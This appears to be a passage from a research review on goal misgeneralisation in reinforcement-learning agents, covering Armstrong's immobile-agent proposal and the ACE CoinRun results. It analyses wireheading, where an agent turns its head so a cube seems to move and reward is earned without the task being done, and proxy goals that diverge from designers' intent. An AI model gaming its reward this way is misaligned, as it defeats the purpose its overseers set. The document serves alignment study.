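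Which key opens the door is effectively a hidden variable that stayed constant during the first half of training. The agent can't see the change in advance and isn't given a label for what has changed. It can only try the old key, fail to get through the door, and learn from the reward that follows.

The reward would drop whether the agent had come to value the old key for its own sake or merely had an outdated expectation about the door. It would also recover in either case, since reward would correct both. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to look at what the agent did with the old key after it found that the door stayed shut.

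An agent can also keep earning its usual reward without learning that a danger has gone, because reward gives it feedback only on what it tries. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) tested agents in mazes where lava that had been deadly became safe and opened a shortcut. DreamerV2, which learns a model of the world and practises in it, kept away from the lava and never found the shortcut, although it had adapted quickly, and faster than the ordinary agent, when the key changed.

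### Adding sensors and carrying over the dynamics

A robot may also gain new sensors, which changes its input format. In *Transfer RL Across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) reuse part of what the old agent learned without specifying which new inputs correspond to which old ones.

The old agent trains two predictors on the output of its encoder. Given the current encoding and an action, $\hat P$ predicts the next encoding and $\hat R$ predicts the immediate reward. When the sensors change, the new agent gets a new encoder and a new policy, both untrained, but keeps the two predictors and freezes them. It then minimises

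$$L_{\text{base}}+\lambda(L_P+L_R),$$

where $L_{\text{base}}$ is the loss of the ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, $L_P$ and $L_R$ measure the predictors' errors, and $\lambda$ sets their weight. Since the predictors can't change, the encoder has to translate the new observations into a form in which the old predictions hold.

The experiments used three simulated walking and running robots. Extra sensors increased the observation from 17 numbers to 145 for two of them, and from 11 to 91 for the third. Averaged over ten random seeds, the method learned better than training from scratch and three other baselines, one of which froze the old policy's final layers and retrained only the encoder. The gain was smaller for Walker2d, whose movements are harder to predict. In a test on another robot, HalfCheetah, carrying over just one of the two predictors also helped.

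The frozen reward predictor is the closest thing here to an old goal, but the new agent checks it against the actual reward at every update. The new policy also starts untrained, so it can't inherit a proxy goal from the old one. The method assumes that each new observation corresponds to an old one with the same dynamics and reward. Extra sensors may therefore let the new agent distinguish cases that the old agent couldn't, but those cases must have the same value, so the designer has already decided how the goal extends to the new distinctions.

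### Reward as an input to the policy

Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, train a policy whose only input is the history of its own actions and the rewards that followed. If the camera, colours or viewpoint change but the reward doesn't, the policy's input stays the same.

As with the repeated pulls of the lever, an agent can use past rewards to infer a state it can't see. Reward often depends on position, so it can help the agent find a target. Suppose that an agent on a line earns more the closer it is to the target. If a step to the right increases the reward, the target is to the right. In two dimensions, the agent needs at least two exploratory steps to locate the target.

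Byrd and colleagues use a network with memory and guide its training with the actions of an expert that can see. Compared with policies that received the full state, the reward-based policies performed 95% as well at moving a point to a target, 66% as well at balancing a pole on a cart, and 70% as well at driving a racing car. In a six-dimensional version of the first task, performance fell to 57% of the maximum.

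The policies then worked in new views without further training. Changing the colours made no clear difference. A driving policy trained in a flat, top-down world also worked in a 3D version, and it steered a simulated wheeled robot through two scanned buildings. But the reward has to be informative almost everywhere, so the researchers replaced the racing game's sparse reward with one based on the car's heading and its distance from the next waypoint.

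This is a zero-shot test, but the agent still receives a reward at every step that indicates whether it is on course. In the scanned buildings, the reward came from the robot's position relative to a recorded route, so the researchers had already defined correct driving there. If they had recorded a different route, the agent would presumably have tried to follow that one.

Byrd and colleagues also tested a version that didn't need the true reward during use. For the pole-balancing task, they collected 100,000 samples from a camera view and trained a network to estimate the reward from the image. With the estimated reward, the policy scored 736, compared with 836 in its original setting. A conventional policy using an estimate of the full state scored 189, about the same as random actions. The estimator still had to learn from correct rewards in the new view, so the policy didn't have to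 extend the goal to that view by itself.

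## A fixed agent that is given movement: a proposed test and a partial trial in CoinRun

The agents that discovered new variables and actions kept receiving reward afterwards. In 2021, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed an experiment in which an agent would learn a goal while fixed in one place and then gain the ability to walk around. From then on, it would keep learning about its world but get no further information about reward to show how the goal applied there. Nobody seems to have built this experiment, though Armstrong and others later tried part of the idea in CoinRun.

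### Concepts that come apart

The proposal grew out of Armstrong's work on model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates splintering with the definition of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together. Then medicine advanced, and people whose hearts had stopped could be up and about the next day. An AI police officer with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The model has splintered because the features that the concept grouped together no longer always occur together.

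Franklin and colleagues call the remedy concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a goal or a reward function, they call it value extrapolation.

In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a continuum of changes, from a car in a new colour to a complete change of ontology. Some old concepts have one clear successor, while others have several. "Temperature" led both to a quantity that physicists define through energy and entropy and to the study of how warm things feel. Armstrong has a general formalism for such changes, but he says he doesn't know whether it is useful except as a thinking tool.

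For reward functions, the basic condition is easy to write down. A new reward function $R^*$ fits the old one, $R$, if

$$R^*(s)=R(q(s))$$

for every detailed situation $s$ that training covered, where $q$ forgets the new details. Many functions pass this test, including silly ones that stop paying next Tuesday, so only the reasonably simple ones are worth considering. Extra detail does no harm as long as those functions agree wherever the agent can go. Where they disagree, the reward has splintered. In Armstrong's proposal, both the agent's surroundings and its own model of them would change.

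### The fixed agent and its cubes

In *Immobile AI makes a move*, Armstrong (2021) imagines an agent in a 3D world like DeepMind's XLand. At first it can't walk or change its field of vision, but it has a laser that picks up and moves objects. Black cubes drop in front of it at irregular intervals. The agent earns reward for moving them to the bottom right of its view, where another agent collects them. The agents form a chain that moves cubes across the map.

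After training, the agent becomes fully mobile. It goes on learning about the 3D world, much as DeepMind's agents learned through play, but it learns nothing more about its reward function. Armstrong lists two obvious ways to extend the original reward:

- The ultra-conservative agent goes back to its post, looks straight ahead and resumes moving cubes with the laser.
- The wireheaded agent arranges for a cube to move down and to the right in its field of view, perhaps by turning its head. (Wireheading means manipulating the reward or its measurement without achieving what it was supposed to measure.)

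A third extension, which Armstrong doesn't list, follows from the role of the chain: the agent could help to carry cubes across the map.

To see why all three fit the training data, let $x$ be a cube's position in the world and $c$ the agent's position and direction of gaze. The cube's place in the view is some function $v=f(x,c)$. During training, $c$ always had the same value $c_0$, so for cubes on the floor, each place in the view corresponded to one place in the world. A cube at the bottom right of the view was therefore also at the collection point, and the next agent then took it further along the route. If every success counts as 1, the three rewards can't be told apart until the agent moves:

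| What happens | Work from the post | Cube at bottom right of view | Cube advances along the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the laser moves a cube to the bottom right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training: a cube stays where it fell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later: the agent returns to its post and does the same job | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Later: the agent looks up and to the left, so a stationary cube slides down and to the right in its view | 0 | 1 | 0 |
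| Later: the agent carries a cube along the route in the middle of its view | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This assumes that the next agent always collected the cube. If it sometimes failed and the fixed agent still earned its reward, the training data would be evidence against the third reading.

The ability to move refines the agent's state space, because "cube at the bottom right" now splits according to where the agent stands and looks. It also enlarges that space by adding the rest of the map. Which behaviour is correct depends on what the designer wanted. Carrying cubes might help if the chain has a bottleneck, but it could also get in the way of the other agents. Turning the head is clearly wrong if anyone wants the cubes moved. De Blanc objected to defining goals by an agent's inputs because the agent could manipulate those inputs, as the wireheaded agent does.

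### Four aims, and what a Bayesian agent would do

Armstrong sets out four research aims. The first is to get the agent to generalise from its single viewpoint to the 3D world without programmers coding the transition. The second, which he considers key, is to get the agent to generate candidate reward functions, including the conservative and wireheaded ones, perhaps with a bonus for making them very different. The third is to find out what the agent needs in order to select the "true" reward, which may include asking the programmers for more information. This aim also covers how the agent might behave conservatively by satisfying as many candidates as possible. The fourth is to analyse how the agent's implicit features change when it starts to move.

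Rohin Shah, who later led the work on Monster Gridworld, commented that the proposal seemed closely related to inverse reward design. This method treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence of what they wanted in the training environment, and leaves open what they want elsewhere. Shah added that at least one project at CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, had tried to scale it up but struggled to get it working. Adam Gleave replied that the method would do well here because it keeps an explicit distribution over possible reward functions, but that so would Bayesian versions of other approaches, such as inferring the reward from demonstrations or from people's comparisons of pairs of outcomes. Shah agreed, though he didn't think CHAI had experience with deep-learning versions of these.

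A distribution over rewards keeps the alternatives alive but doesn't choose between them. If two candidates $R_i$ and $R_j$ predict the training data $D$ equally well, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R_i\mid D)}{P(R_j\mid D)}=\frac{P(R_i)}{P(R_j)}.$$

Moving a million more cubes from the same spot wouldn't settle the choice, just as further training on yellow lines wouldn't, so the choice has to come from the prior or from new information. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that wireheading is always the best explanation of the training data because it fits perfectly. He strongly believes that, for an agent with a good world model, a reward about the real world would rank not far below it, but he hasn't proven this.

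The agent could also act without choosing, and here the rule for combining the candidates matters a great deal. Suppose that laser work from the post earns 1 point a minute under all three rewards, while turning the head earns 10 points a minute under the view reward and nothing under the others. If the agent divides its time between these two activities and weighs the three rewards equally, its best division is:

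| Quantity the agent maximises | Time at the post | Time turning its head |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three rewards | 0% | 100% |
| Sum of their logarithms | 74% | 26% |
| Smallest of the three rewards | 100% | 0% |

Averaging lets the easiest reward dominate. Armstrong suggests in the interview that an agent could instead add the logarithms of the candidate rewards, which gives diminishing returns to each, but that agent would still spend a quarter of its time on the useless activity. He calls conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method" and accepts that it doesn't really work when one candidate strictly opposes another. Taking the minimum gives a sensible answer in this example only because the candidates include a reward that turning the head doesn't satisfy.

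As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an implementation of the immobile-agent test, though a team could have built something very similar without using Armstrong's title or terms. Armstrong moved on to simpler settings. He and his colleagues started with image classification because it seemed easier, then turned to CoinRun.

### Two explanations for the same coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used an algorithm called ACE, short for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". Several of them worked at Aligned AI, a company that Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman had founded. They trained the agent as Langosco and colleagues had, with the coin always at the right-hand end, and then proceeded in five steps:

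1. The agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. That is at most 2,500 moments, with no reward information attached.
2. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions. $R_0$ corresponded to reaching the right and $R_1$ to getting the coin.
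3. A human overseer looked at two images, each of which scored highly under one candidate, and picked the one that showed success. This supplied a single bit of information.
4. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with random coins, using its own estimate of $R_1$ as the reward.
5. The researchers tested it on 50,000 other levels of that kind.

A second version, the "prudent" agent, skipped the human choice and maximised the average of $R_0$ and $R_1$.

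The paper describes ACE as proprietary and doesn't explain how it works inside, but the general approach has precedents. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but differ on unlabelled data, then uses a few labels to choose one. With two reward hypotheses, the training loss for such a method would look roughly like this:

$$L=L_{\text{fit}}(R_0)+L_{\text{fit}}(R_1)+\lambda L_{\text{agree}}.$$

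The first two terms penalise wrong predictions on the labelled training images. The third, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises agreement between the hypotheses on the unlabelled images. The hypotheses can differ on an image of the agent touching a coin in mid-level, or on one of the agent at the right-hand wall with no coin in sight. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via* (2025), a later account of the algorithm, describes a loss that encourages "selective, confident disagreement". Presumably the hypotheses should still agree on an image of the agent running along empty floor, which neither goal rewards.

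The unlabelled images also determine which hypotheses are worth considering. In the interview, Armstrong gives the example of a task in which every picture shows the same digit twice, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit would be enough to classify the picture. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can differ. If the pictures instead combined the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different features would matter.

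The method may therefore depend on how the agent happens to explore. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) tested related methods on simple classification tasks and found that their performance was highly sensitive to the mix of unlabelled data. One method found both the intended and the misleading rule when the mix was balanced, but missed the intended rule when the features behind the two rules were inversely correlated. Armstrong and colleagues don't report varying the mix of images in CoinRun. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reports that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many examples, but this concerns only the number of examples, not the mix.

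### From 59% to 72%

The baseline in the next table is a script that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. Kahn calls this "random actions", which makes it sound much weaker than it is.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
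| ACE agent with the human's choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The standard agent's 59% is little evidence that it sought the coin, since a script with no information about coins does nearly as well. Armstrong and colleagues describe the best result as a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent, but that figure compares how far each agent exceeded the baseline. The ACE agent collected about 21% more coins than the standard agent and missed 28% of them, compared with 41% for the standard agent.

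With 50,000 test levels, sampling error is less than half a percentage point, so these particular agents clearly differed. But the paper doesn't report repeated training runs, and the maze experiments with coloured shapes showed how much an agent's goal can vary with the random seed.

It also doesn't include a control agent with the same amount of practice in the new levels. The standard agent had none, while the ACE agent had 100,000 steps. That is very little compared with the 200 million steps in the standard agent's training, and practice alone seems unlikely to explain a gain of 12.57 points. But it would have been easy to train a control agent for the same 100,000 steps with $R_0$ as its reward. If that agent still got the coin in about 59% of levels, the gain would have to come from the better reward hypothesis.

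Two levels give some direct evidence that the ACE agent sought the coin. In one, both agents jumped over it, but the ACE agent went back while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. In the other, the standard agent stayed on the left, away from some monsters, while the ACE agent went straight to a coin in front of them. However, these levels were hand-picked, and the researchers don't say how many of the remaining misses were deaths and how often the agent passed the coin by. They also don't give the score of an agent trained on randomly placed coins with the true reward, so it is hard to say how close 72% is to the best achievable.

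The prudent agent's instructions may partly explain its lower score. In the original game, touching the coin ends the level, so an agent that takes a coin mid-level can no longer reach the right-hand end. If the same rule applied here, an agent that values both goals should run past the coin, touch the end and come back for the coin, which is more dangerous than going straight for it.

### Could the standard agent have done this alone?

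*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that an ordinary CoinRun agent could extend its goal from what it had already learned. In the experiments, such an agent could hand over control to an expert when it seemed uncertain. It mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after missing the coin, and handing over control at random moments worked better than rules based on the uncertainty of its actions.

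They then trained a second network in the new levels to decide when the expert should take over. With the raw picture as input, this network called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. With only the first agent's internal features as input, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't encode whether a coin is present.

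That may be slightly too strong. Ledges may have been more useful to the second network, and the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained missed visible coins a little less often than invisible ones. Still, if an agent's features contain little or no information about coins, it can't reinterpret its goal as "get the coin" from those features alone. ACE went back to the images, where the coin was visible. The immobile agent might have a similar problem, since it would learn its goal from a single viewpoint and might not learn to represent the parts of the scene that matter once it can walk.

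### How much of the 2021 proposal this tests

| Aim of the 2021 proposal | CoinRun trial |
|---|---|
| Move from one viewpoint to a 3D world | Not tested; the format of the images and the available moves stayed the same |
| Generate candidate rewards, including wireheaded ones | Two candidates, neither of them wireheaded |
| Select the intended reward or act conservatively | One human choice, or the average of the two |
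| Analyse how the agent's features change | Not reported |

The trial covers much of the second aim and some of the third. As in the proposal, the game supplies no reward after the change. In that respect the trial is more demanding than the method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which needs a reliable reward in the levels that separate the goal from its proxy. But the trial isn't a zero-shot test, because the ACE agent trained in the new kind of level.

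The overseer gave ACE information about the reward by choosing between two images, and this choice settled the question that training had left open. The paper's abstract claims that ACE uses "no new reward information in the new environment", but that is true only of information from the game itself. Only the prudent agent worked without the overseer's choice, and it got the coin in 65% of levels. A footnote says that the agent will eventually be able to choose for itself. The team's announcement, *Alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly*, says that the team already had methods for this but leaves them for another post. The 2025 account of ACE still describes using a few correct labels to select a hypothesis, or keeping the whole set of hypotheses to express uncertainty.

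Kahn instead gives the impression that ACE tests which objective best accounts for the new data. Data without rewards can show that two goals no longer coincide, but not which one the designer meant. A reader of the announcement argued that any agent capable of doing science would notice the two hypotheses and could simply try each, or ask a human. Trying each would teach the agent nothing about the goal if neither attempt produced a reward. Asking would help, and the ACE agent did ask.

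The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", claims more than this evidence supports. The agent pursued the coin more often in one game, where a person could easily tell the two candidate goals apart, and it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Outsiders also couldn't check the algorithm from the paper. The paper's conclusion more modestly calls success in one test environment "a good start".

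The immobile agent would be harder to correct with the same method. In CoinRun, the overseer could recognise success from the agent's own images, because only one of them showed the agent at the coin. A cube at the bottom right of the immobile agent's view would look much the same whether the agent had moved the cube or turned its head. To tell which had happened, the overseer would need an outside view of the scene, or at least a record of where the agent was standing and looking.
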